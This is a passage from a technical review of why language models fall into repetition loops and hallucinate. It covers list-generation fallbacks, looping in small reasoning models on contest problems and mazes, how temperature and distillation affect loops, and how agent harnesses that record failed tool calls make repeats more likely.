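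Some hallucinations have other causes. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports on Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinations from instruction-tuned versions, the model had already assigned substantial probability to the correct answer, and this share rose steadily with size. These errors are not fallbacks as Ivgi and colleagues use the term, because the model had at least some of the relevant knowledge. Questions about invented people avoid this complication because they have no correct answer.

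Strong models sometimes guess when they could admit that they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to the usual training and evaluation methods, which reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports that uncertain inputs produce a distinct pattern inside models, but that this pattern has little influence on the output. If this finding is right, models already have a signal that could be used to stop them from guessing, but training has not taught them to use it.

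### The same order within one answer

The planets list also shows the order of fallbacks within a single output, with correct answers first, then hallucinations, then repeats. Pythia-12B followed this order on almost all of the 95 questions, and the other models behaved similarly.

To test whether the order could be chance, Ivgi and colleagues gave each repeat a rank of 1, each hallucination a 2 and each correct answer a 3. If $f_i$ is the rank of entry $i$ in a list of $n$, their score is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the rank stays the same or falls:

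$$\text{ShiftScore} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}[f_{i+1} \le f_i]$$

The paper's formula has the inequality reversed, probably by mistake. The planets list scores a perfect 1, while random shuffles of the same 25 labels would average about 0.67. For every model and dataset tested, the real lists scored higher than shuffled ones, with a p-value below $10^{-8}$.

A high score on this test mainly shows that answers of the same kind cluster together. If the labels in the planets list ran backwards, with all 12 repeats first, the list would still score 0.92, because 22 of its 24 neighbouring pairs have equal ranks. The paper's plots of individual lists are better evidence for the direction, because they show the sequence clearly.

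Part of the sequence follows from the scoring rules. The first entry can't be a repeat, and each correct answer counts only once, so correct answers run out. But the rules don't require hallucinations to come before repeats, since a model could write "Mercury" again on line nine. Hallucinations probably come first because some new names are still plausible enough to compete with the old ones. As the model uses these up, repeating an old answer becomes relatively more probable. Self-reinforcement then keeps the model repeating, so it rarely returns to new answers.

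The shift is also gradual. When Llama 3 8B wrote a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, it began with mostly accurate statements about her films, then invented details about her parents and brothers. It then restated her roles in slightly different words before repeating earlier sentences exactly. Unlike a typical repetition loop, the output eventually ended.

Ivgi and colleagues tracked the decline by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its total length. If each word is one token, "I like it but I like it but" scores 0.5. Any text scores lower as it gets longer, because common words recur, so they compared the models' text with Wikipedia passages. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens usually scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Scores for the weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and Llama 3 8B's scores also fell, but more slowly.

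The researchers also checked whether models fall back on reciting passages from their training data. They found no copied sequence longer than a few tokens, apart from stock phrases such as the opening of a Java program.

### Why sampling trades repeats for hallucinations

Random sampling gives a model a way out of a loop. Ivgi and colleagues point out that even when a model copies each token with a probability of 0.99, it will eventually draw a different one. At that rate, the chance of still being in the loop after 300 tokens is about 5%. But self-reinforcement can push the copying probability much closer to 1. At 0.99997, the value in the Gemma loop, a model has a 97% chance of staying in the loop for another 1,000 tokens.

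Breaking a repetition loop by sampling doesn't give the model the knowledge it lacks. Once a model has listed all eight planets, any new name is wrong, so unless sampling happens to end the list, it can only replace a repeated "Mars" with a wrong answer such as "Titan".

Ivgi and colleagues saw this trade-off when they generated five answers to each question with Pythia-12B at a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures produced fewer repeats, more hallucinations and fewer correct answers. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always chooses it, but sampling at a temperature of 1 misses it almost half the time. The pattern was the same with two smaller Pythia models and with top-p sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, larger models still repeated less and hallucinated more than smaller ones.

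The trade can leave users worse off. Anyone can see that a list with "Mars" on 21 lines has gone wrong, and a loop detector can flag it automatically. A list of 25 different names looks fine unless the reader knows the subject. A lower loop rate at a higher temperature is therefore not an improvement in itself, and anyone who reports one should also report accuracy. (In reasoning models, as Pipis and colleagues found, a higher temperature reduces looping without correcting the learning errors behind it.)

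### Repetition in much larger models

The largest model in the Ivgi study had 70 billion parameters. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* covers 16 open models from four families, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a short opening such as "Actually," or "This article presents", without the usual chat formatting, and let it write up to 4,096 tokens. They sampled 16,000 outputs per model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

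An output counted as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. By this rule, about 17,000 of the 256,000 outputs (6.8%) were degenerate. In more than 96% of those cases, the repetition continued until the model reached the length limit. So repetition also occurs in larger models, even with moderately random sampling.

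The gap between DeepSeek (1.9%) and Qwen (10.3%) could reflect model size, training or both. The two DeepSeek models each have 671 billion parameters, while the seven Qwen models range from 7 to 480 billion, and the study does not break the rates down by size.

The model families also repeated themselves in different ways. In DeepSeek's degenerate outputs, the repetition began after about 3,000 characters on average, compared with 6,300 for Qwen and 6,900 for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. The repeated phrase averaged 250 characters in Qwen and 42 in GPT-OSS, which often repeated the marks that open and close a block of code. Llama models sometimes repeated links to social media accounts, and in one case the links led to real personal pages.

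Some of these loops seem to begin when a text has reached its natural end but the model has not emitted an end token. More than a quarter of the degenerate outputs from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite phrases such as "let me know" or "feel free to", and in one GPT-OSS example the model kept thanking itself and wishing itself a fantastic day. Lack of knowledge does not obviously explain these loops, because a prompt like "Actually," requires no facts and the model can continue however it likes. Having nothing left to say may still cause loops in much the same way as not knowing an answer.

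### Loops between two models

A conversation between two models can get stuck in a similar way. In one informal experiment, two copies of the same model talked to each other for 30 turns, starting from an invitation to discuss anything. Each reply became part of the other copy's prompt, so repeated phrases could accumulate as they do in a single text, and no human stepped in to change the subject.

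Two copies of GPT-5.2, a far stronger model than any Pythia, had to talk to each other about climbing. They began with ordinary advice, moved on to why difficulty grades vary between gyms, then to how to explain this to a stranger, and ended up repeating the same two short sentences to each other. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less often. After discussing self-awareness, its two copies said goodbye and exchanged several blank messages, until one of them wrote that the silence had become a loop.

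Other conversations looped without repeating a sentence exactly. Two copies of OLMo 3.1 kept exchanging farewells, each with new nautical imagery such as calm harbours and kind winds. A search for repeated text would miss this loop, as it misses many self-correction loops.

The same experiment included several checkpoints of OLMo from different points in its post-training. Early in supervised fine-tuning, the copies repeated offers of help with longer and longer chains of postscripts. By step 6,000 of that stage, all five conversations were repeating word for word. The next stage, which trains a model on preferences between answers, brought back varied topics such as programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. After 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, however, four of the five conversations had shrunk to short meditative lines about being present together. Five conversations per checkpoint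 are too few for reliable rates, but loops did not become steadily rarer with more training in these results.

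## Why small reasoning models get stuck

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. It tries a step, checks the result, and goes back to try again if something looks wrong. It learns to do this in post-training, through reinforcement learning or distillation. Reinforcement learning rewards chains that end in a correct answer, while distillation trains a student model on chains that a teacher model wrote.

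Backtracking can rescue a solution, but it can also lead to loops. Suppose a model derives an equation, reaches a contradiction and starts again. It faces the same decision as before, and the only new information in its context is the record of the failed attempt. If it makes the same choice, it will reach the same contradiction and backtrack again.

Models that rarely backtrack have fewer chances to get stuck in a loop. *Circular Reasoning* reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 repeated whole sentences in a loop on 37% of a set of difficult prompts. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, never did so at the same settings.

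But rechecking can also help a model escape a loop. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a student model trained on reasoning chains from which a filter had removed the "Wait" tokens. On one problem, the model correctly wrote that the proper divisors of 220 add up to 284, then repeated this until it reached its limit of 8,192 tokens. The researchers think that habitually checking its work would have stopped the loop. This is only one case, but it suggests that removing hesitation from training data is not a safe way to prevent loops.

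A longer reasoning chain does not necessarily mean deeper reasoning. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems, the small reasoning model Nemotron-4B tended either to finish in under 2,000 tokens, with 88% of those answers correct, or to run for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% correct. The short answers probably came from the easier of these problems, but the extra tokens still rarely led to a correct answer.

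### Loop rates on contest problems

In the main study of loops in reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for a total of 7,200 responses per model. Each response could be up to 30,000 tokens long. They did not use a repetition penalty, a common setting that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

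All nine models looped at low temperatures. The table shows the rates for greedy decoding, under their 30-gram rule.

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
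| OpenThinker3-7B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family, but size predicts looping poorly across families. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped less often than a distilled Qwen model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

Greedy decoding produces nearly the same text every time, so these rates rest on 60 problems rather than 1,200 independent responses. QwQ's 4% amounts to two or three problems. The gap between 76% and 37% is too large to be chance, but the gap between the two Phi models (the "plus" version had some extra reinforcement learning) means little. The same pattern of size and distillation appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

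The most informative comparison is between the OpenThinker students and their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often under the same decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped far more often than QwQ-32B, so it must have learned some of those probabilities incorrectly. Pipis and colleagues call such mismatches errors in learning and consider them a key cause of loops. But both students are smaller than QwQ-32B, the only teacher in the study, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

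Harder problems led to more loops. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 and compared the 20 easiest with the 20 hardest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

The Phi-4 reasoning models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Models reach that point more often on easy problems. These loops look more like the ones that begin when a text is finished but the model doesn't emit an end token, and difficulty can't explain them.

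### Letting the teacher take over

To see what the student was missing, Pipis and colleagues examined two loops from OpenThinker3-1.5B. The first problem splits the letters A to L into six pairs, each in alphabetical order, and asks how likely the alphabetically last pair is to contain G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept repeating that each pair is in alphabetical order. It never reached the useful observation that if the last pair contains G, no pair can consist of two letters after G.

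The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and let both models continue from there. The student looped in all five of its greedy continuations, and the teacher looped in none of its five. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each one contained a key insight. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only 1 of the student's.

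The second problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student correctly derived that the four digits in odd positions and the four in even positions must each add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It flagged the contradiction, started again, and repeated the mistake several more times. Starting from the first contradiction, all 50 of the teacher's sampled continuations corrected the error, compared with 19 of the student's.

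The student later left this loop and entered another, repeatedly checking the same sums of three digits. When the researchers gave the teacher the text up to this later point, it got stuck too, in all five greedy continuations. By then the context contained several rounds of the student's confused reasoning. A weaker model's text can apparently make a stronger one loop, so a loop doesn't depend only on the model that is currently writing. Two traces can't show how common any of this is, but they show two patterns, one in which the model avoids the next step and one in which it takes the same wrong step each time.

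### How an easy step beats a hard one

Pipis and colleagues explain the first pattern with a short proof. In their setup, a teacher's next step is either a hard one that makes progress, such as the next line of a proof, or an easy one that leads back, such as restating a fact. There are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct hard step. In situation $i$, the teacher takes the hard step $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and the easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$.

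Now suppose that the student can't tell the situations apart. It knows that some hard step is due but not which one, so it has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ everywhere. Training minimises its average loss,

$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't reduce the loss, so a small increase must be worth the same for every step:

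$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} \quad \text{for every } i$$

The probabilities are therefore proportional to $p$ and $(1-p)/n$. One copy of the first and $n$ copies of the second already add up to 1, which gives

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

When the student can't tell $n$ hard steps apart, it splits their probability among them, and the easy step's probability stays the same. If the teacher always gives the easy step a probability of $p = 0.3$ and the correct hard step 0.7, a student that confuses two hard steps gives each 0.35. Greedy decoding then still moves forward, although it picks the right hard step only half the time. With three, each gets about 0.23, and the easy step becomes the most likely. In general, greedy decoding picks the easy step once $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which is about 2.3 here.

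If the easy step also brings the model back to the same decision, greedy decoding will choose it again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but the student in their proof is only imitating its teacher as well as possible, given what it can't distinguish. A smaller model can presumably distinguish less, which would make $n$ larger and loops more likely.

The proof fits real text only loosely. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, not a whole step. If five possible next steps all begin with "So", that word has their combined probability of 0.7 and beats "Wait" at 0.3. The model would then start to move forward, and the competition would be decided later in the sentence. Real student models are also rarely completely unable to tell the steps apart.

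### A maze with one difficult turn

The researchers tested the idea by training small transformers to find their way through a graph, a setting where every step is visible. A start node leads to a central node, the root, and five separate paths run from the root to five endpoints. The model receives a list of all the connections, with random labels, and the names of the start and the goal. It must then write a walk from the start to the goal.

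In the training examples, the walk moves one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Nearly every step is easy because each node on a path has only one way forward, which the model can look up in the list. The exception is the root, where the model must work out which of the five paths ends at the goal. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had already shown in 2024 that transformers trained in the usual way fail to learn this choice.

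If the model can't choose, it should give each path 0.14 and the jump back 0.3, and greedy decoding should send it back and forth between the start and the root. That is largely what happened. On paths four steps long, a model with 85 million parameters reached the goal in only 5.48% of greedy walks, whereas picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the paths were two steps long, the model learned the turn, solved nearly every maze and did not loop. (A padding error affected the first version of these experiments. After retraining the models, the researchers reported that some details had changed but the main conclusions stood.)

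Another experiment on the short maze tested the effect of size alone. It compared three models trained on the same task with the same settings, using more possible labels to make the task harder. The 12-layer model, with 85 million parameters, still solved it almost perfectly and never went back from the root to the start under greedy decoding. The 2-layer model, with 14.2 million parameters, went back about 10 times per walk, and the 1-layer model, with 7.1 million, about 53 times. Because only size differed, this is the cleanest evidence that a lack of capacity can cause loops, although these models are tiny and the task is artificial.

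The small models were also worse than the proof predicts. Averaged over walks, the 1-layer model assigned a probability of 0.53 to the jump back and the 2-layer model 0.36, compared with the teacher's 0.3. The large model also overestimated this probability, but only early in training on the longer maze. This may be because networks learn simple, frequent patterns first. If so, a model with too little training would loop for much the same reason as one with too few parameters.

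### Making the same mistake again

The second pattern, in which a model keeps returning to one wrong step, can arise even when there is nothing hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each walk took one of the five paths from the root at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if that path was wrong. The model only had to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2.

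It came close, with errors of around 0.05, but the errors were correlated between visits to the root. A path that was slightly ahead at the first visit usually stayed ahead at the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing it. Greedy walks went down their most visited path almost 12 times on average, and only 44% reached the goal.

The model's leanings at the root persist between visits even when self-reinforcement can't explain them. Each visit leaves a copy of the model's first choice in the context, which could make that choice more likely next time. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, yet it was still the same at consecutive visits 60% of the time, compared with roughly 20% if the errors were independent.

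In another version with ten paths, both mechanisms worked together. The teacher took the right path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Once a walk has tried a path and failed, the student can recognise that path as one of the four, so its best estimate of the teacher's probability of taking it is 0.125. It can't tell the other nine apart, so they share the remaining 0.875, about 0.097 each. This makes the path that just failed more probable than any single alternative, which would explain why the model went down its favourite path about 17 times per greedy walk.

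Better training examples removed the problem in the five-path maze. When the training walks were slightly more likely to take untried paths, greedy decoding never took the same path twice and always reached the goal. In the first maze, bad examples made looping worse. Even if only one training walk in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of jumping back climbed towards 1 as a loop went on.

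### What a higher temperature can and can't fix

Model providers often recommend a fairly high temperature for reasoning models to avoid loops. In the AIME tests, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the student models' reasoning chains remained longer than their teacher's.

The example with five hard steps shows why. The table shows how different temperatures change the student's probabilities of 0.3 for the easy step and 0.14 for each hard one. The last column gives the average number of attempts the model needs before it takes the right step, assuming that every wrong choice leads back to the same decision.

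| Temperature | Easy step | Right hard step | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | never succeeds |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 9.6 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 7.1 |
| Extremely high | 17% | 17% | 6 |

The teacher, sampling at a temperature of 1, needs 1.4 attempts. No temperature can bring the student close to that, because temperature only flattens or sharpens the probabilities it has learned. At best all six steps become equally likely. (In a real model, so high a temperature would also let in thousands of nonsensical tokens.)

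The maze experiments fit this account. In a version of the difficult maze whose training walks sometimes explored a wrong path, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner would need 24.6. Only about 72% of the model's walks reached the goal within the limit, although the teacher's almost always did. In the maze with five equally likely paths, where the errors were small, the model averaged 29.6 steps at the same temperature, close to its teacher's 29.9. Nearly all of its walks succeeded. Sampling therefore works well against a slight bias, but it works poorly when the model lacks knowledge, because it replaces the loop with a long search.

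### Does size really matter?

By contrast, *Circular Reasoning*, which introduces a set of 700 prompts designed to provoke loops, called LoopBench, reports no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. It suggests that loops come from how models generate text, not from a lack of capacity. The passage reporting the lack of correlation gives no coefficient or statistical test.

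The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Pipis and colleagues | *Circular Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 60 AIME problems | 300 long calculations and 400 logic and planning puzzles |
| Size of open models | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Temperatures | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 0.1, 0.6 and 1 |
| Repetition penalty | none | 1.1 |
| What counts as a loop | a 30-gram that appears 20 times | over 500 tokens of repeating digits, or a repeated group of sentences |

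LoopBench includes calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The model is told not to skip any step. LoopBench counts loops of digits and loops of sentences separately, and the results look quite different when split this way. These are the rates for two Qwen families at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Number loops | Sentence loops |
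|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 30.6% | 61.4% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 30.4% | 45.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 21.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 7.6% |

In both families, the model with 8 billion parameters or fewer had the most sentence loops at all three temperatures. In Qwen3, only number loops increased with model size. Counting both kinds together hides this difference. AIME solutions involve little long decimal arithmetic, so the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted were probably mostly sentence loops, and the two studies largely agree on those.

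Number loops may behave differently from sentence loops. They were about as common in base and instruction-tuned models as in reasoning models, and they seem to start when a calculation fills the recent context with repeating digits. A larger model may even produce more of them if it follows the instruction to write out every digit. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably prevent them. In Phi-4-reasoning, number loops rose from 20% at a temperature of 0.1 to 39% at 1. The repetition penalty probably doesn't help much either, because after a few dozen digits all ten carry the same penalty, whereas in a sentence loop the model can still choose from thousands of words that carry none.

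The penalty may be one reason the two studies report such different looping rates for the same models on AIME. The distilled Qwen 7B looped in 49% of responses under greedy decoding in one study and in 17% at a temperature of 0.1 in the other. For the 32B version, the rates were 37% and 10%. The detection rules and the slight difference in temperature could also have contributed.

LoopBench also leaves out the sizes at which the effect is largest. In the AIME results, the distilled Qwen models improved by 27 percentage points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters but by only 12 between 7 and 32 billion.

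Some of the LoopBench prompts have faults that better reasoning can't overcome. One asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer is a row of 700 zeros, which the detector would flag as a loop. Another asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid, from a corner where the coordinates add up to 0 to one where they add up to 36, that avoids points where the sum is a multiple of 3. Each move changes the sum by 1, so every route has to pass through a point where the sum is 3, and no valid path exists. A model of any size will keep searching if it proceeds as though there is one.

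The disagreement about distillation is partly a matter of definition. Pipis and colleagues compare students with their teacher, while *Circular Reasoning* compares distilled models with models in general. Its main counterexample is a Qwen3-8B distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. At a temperature of 0.6, this model looped on 15% of the prompts, compared with 29% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Distillation therefore doesn't always increase looping, but the student may still loop more than its teacher. The closest match to a teacher in the study is DeepSeek's own reasoning service, which looped on 12% of the prompts, while four older students looped on 41% to 62%. That fits the errors-in-learning account, although the service used its default settings and may run a different version of the model.

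Training can also make loops rare, even in very small models. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-focused models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, all of which went through a training stage meant to remove loops. The final versions each looped in 0.2% to 1.1% of generations.

The evidence favours Pipis and colleagues on sentence loops within a model family, but it does not support a general rule that small models loop and large ones don't. Differences in training can outweigh size, as they did between OpenThinker3-1.5B and the distilled Qwen 32B. Similarly, in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), the reasoning model Tiny Aya L2-Thinker produced much shorter and less repetitive chains than Qwen3.5-4B, with the same context length in training. The type of prompt also matters. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), Qwen3-4B looped on 21% of prompts for structured output but on none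 for prose. Larger models may also appear to loop less partly because they fail in a different way. The larger Gemma 4 models that Lazaridis and colleagues tested often corrected themselves endlessly without repeating a sentence exactly.

Nobody has yet tested the same models, from 1.5 billion parameters upwards, on both the AIME problems and a corrected LoopBench, with one detector and no repetition penalty.

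### Ideas repeat before words do

One LoopBench puzzle is to work out which of twelve people are telling the truth. Qwen3-32B found two solutions, and both satisfy all twelve statements. But it assumed the puzzle should have only one, and concluded that it had made a mistake. It looked for the error, found none, concluded again that both solutions were valid, and again concluded that it was wrong. After a while it was repeating the whole passage word for word.

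*Circular Reasoning* reports that in sentence loops, the reasoning typically starts to repeat before the wording does. The researchers represented each sentence by the model's average activity in its final layer, then sorted the sentences of each reasoning chain into 200 groups. Sentences in the same group tend to serve the same purpose even if their wording differs. For example, one group from Qwen3-8B contained both "This is getting too complicated" and a proposal to read the problem again. In the loops they examined, the chain began to cycle through the same few groups before any text repeated exactly.

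Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" became unusually frequent just before the repetition started, and the model attended more to earlier copies of them. The researchers interpret this as a trigger of the loop, but it could equally be a symptom, since a model that is stuck for any reason will write "Wait" more often. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* uses different measurements and also finds that attention becomes abnormal before the repetition begins.

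The first of the two OpenThinker traces followed the same course. The student explained the alphabetical order of the pairs in several ways, briefly moved on, restated the goal of the problem a few times, and then got stuck on a single sentence, long after its reasoning had stopped making progress.

To estimate how early the signs appear, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the internal states typical of a loop and raised an alarm when its score stayed high over several sentences. Across eight models, the alarm came before the first exact repetition in 64% to 76% of sentence loops, and in those cases it came 37 to 51 sentences early on average. It also went off in 24% to 34% of chains that never looped. Some of those false alarms may be classifier mistakes, but a model can also circle around a point for a while and then move on.

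## Why small agents repeat a tool call that has failed

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar or a file system, by a program called a harness. The model writes a call, for example `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. The harness runs it, adds the call and its result to the transcript, and asks the model to continue. An agent therefore gets new information from outside, unlike a model that loops in its own reasoning. If the call fails, the harness adds the failed call and the error message in the same way, which is meant to make the model try something else.

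Small models often repeat a tool call that has failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, describes a run in which Qwen2.5-0.5B converted 88 kilometres to miles and then had to write the result to a file. For the file's content it wrote the code `str(54.6806)`, where the harness apparently expected a plain value. The call failed, and the model repeated it unchanged four times, until it ran out of steps.

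### Does recording the failure help?

To find out whether an error message steers a model away from its mistake, Gumaan compares the probability of the failed call before and after the harness records the failure. If $a$ is the failed call, $C$ the transcript before the attempt and $C_{\text{fail}}$ the transcript with the call and its error message added, the corrective gain is

$$G = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C_{\text{fail}})$$

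The gain is positive if the record made the model less likely to repeat the call, as intended, and negative if it made a repeat more likely. Gain is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan made each failing call by adding one fault to a correct call, such as a misspelled tool name or a date written as "September 19, 2026", so every model faced the same kinds of mistake. In a second test, three of the models received short Python programs, each with a bug, and the interpreter's real output.

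The gain was negative for every model in both tests. For the office tools, it averaged −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 per token. Since $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. (Gumaan calls this a factor of 2.8 in the odds, but the measure uses probabilities.) Over a call of 17 tokens, these factors multiply to about 40 million, which would raise a probability of one in a billion to only 4%.

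A more intuitive measure is the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, this share rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The table shows the share for each model and how often greedy decoding would have reproduced the failed call exactly.

| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Share before failure | Share after failure | Exact repeats after failure |
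|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 5% | 48% | 27% |

No model would have written the failing call before the failure. Afterwards, the models wrote it 19% of the time on average, but nearly all of that comes from the SmolLM2 family. The failing call's share among four candidates also leaves out everything else a model might write, so Llama can have a share of 25% and no exact repeats. The negative gain is general across these models, but exact repetition at the first opportunity is much less general.

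### Copying the call or misunderstanding the error

Recording a failure does two things at once. It puts the wording of the call into the context, where copying mechanisms such as induction heads can use it, and it adds the information that the call failed. Gumaan separates the two with a third transcript, $C_{\text{neutral}}$, in which the harness acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. The total rise in log-probability is then

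$$-G = \underbrace{\log p(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}}) - \log p(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log p(a \mid C_{\text{fail}}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{effect of the error message}}$$

In the office test, copying contributed 14.5 nats on average, or 83% of the total. The error message should have made the failed call less likely, but it added another 2.8 nats. One possible reason is that an error message usually has to name the tool and the faulty argument again. In the Python test, the error message did help slightly, but copying had a much larger effect. For SmolLM2-360M, the error message lowered the log-probability of the faulty program by 0.7 nats, while copying raised it by 71.

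Copying makes any similar call more likely, including the correct one, which usually differs from the failed call in only one name or value. But the correct call gained only 4.3 nats on average, 13.1 nats less than the failed call.

Gumaan concludes that the problem lies in the harness and not in the model's grasp of error messages. The first half of this is well supported, because most of the rise occurs even when the message is neutral. The second half is less convincing, because these models not only copy too much but also make very little use of the error message. A model that used it well would show a large negative second term, and none of them did. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a false report of success, the average probability of repeating the call barely changed.

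### Repairs to the transcript

If copying is the main cause of repeated calls, a clearer error message should help little and removing the call's wording should help a lot. Gumaan tested this by recording the same failures in different ways. Reducing the error message to its category name made no measurable difference to the probability of a repeat, nor did adding a hint about the right argument or instructing the model not to repeat a failed call.

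However, more copies of the call made a repeat more likely. When the error message quoted the failed call, as Python's often do, a repeat became 0.7 nats more likely. A second identical failure added 3.3 nats, so self-reinforcement also occurs when every copy comes with an error message.

Repetition fell when the harness replaced the failed call with a short description, for example that the first attempt to create an event had failed because of a badly formatted argument. This cut the average effect by 76%, from 17.4 to 4.1 nats. Exact repeats fell to 2% in one model and to zero in the other five. In a test with two of the models, a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, which suggests that removing the failed call's wording mattered more than explaining the error.

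These tests all measure probabilities at one fixed point. To see what happens when a model makes its own mistakes, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding, taking up to six steps on each. The last two rows of the table show runs with a ban that stops the model from generating a call that has already failed.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved (of 24) | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop (of 24) |
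|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 10 | 31% | 7 |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat | 14 | 24% | 4 |
| Replaces the call with a description | 8 | 16% | 2 |
| Deletes the attempt | 8 | 80% | 16 |
| Keeps the call and the error, with a ban | 10 | 8% | 3 |
| Replaces the call, with a ban | 8 | 7% | 1 |

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option, although earlier work had recommended it. Deletion restores the exact transcript that led to the mistake, and greedy decoding always continues the same transcript in the same way. The 80% repeat rate is close to the maximum, because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat, so five failures contain at most four repeats. With random sampling, the model would have some chance of writing a different call, so the repeat rate would probably be lower.

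The transcript therefore needs to change after a failure, but preferably without including the failed call. In a parallel case from a mechanical puzzle, *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that an agent repeated sequences of actions less often when its observations were noisier, and that runs with less repetition tended to succeed more often. Noise may help because it keeps the agent from seeing the same situation twice.

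With an instruction not to repeat, the agent solved four more tasks, but exact repeats fell only from 31% to 24%, which could easily be chance. Gumaan gives no firm explanation for this result, and the test covers only one model and 24 tasks. The instruction seems to be a poor remedy for repetition but may still be worth including.

Neither the description nor the ban led to more solved tasks. In the kilometre task, the description did not stop the repetition, because the goal and the list of tools were still there and led the model to the same call again. With the ban, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

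### Calls in the wrong form

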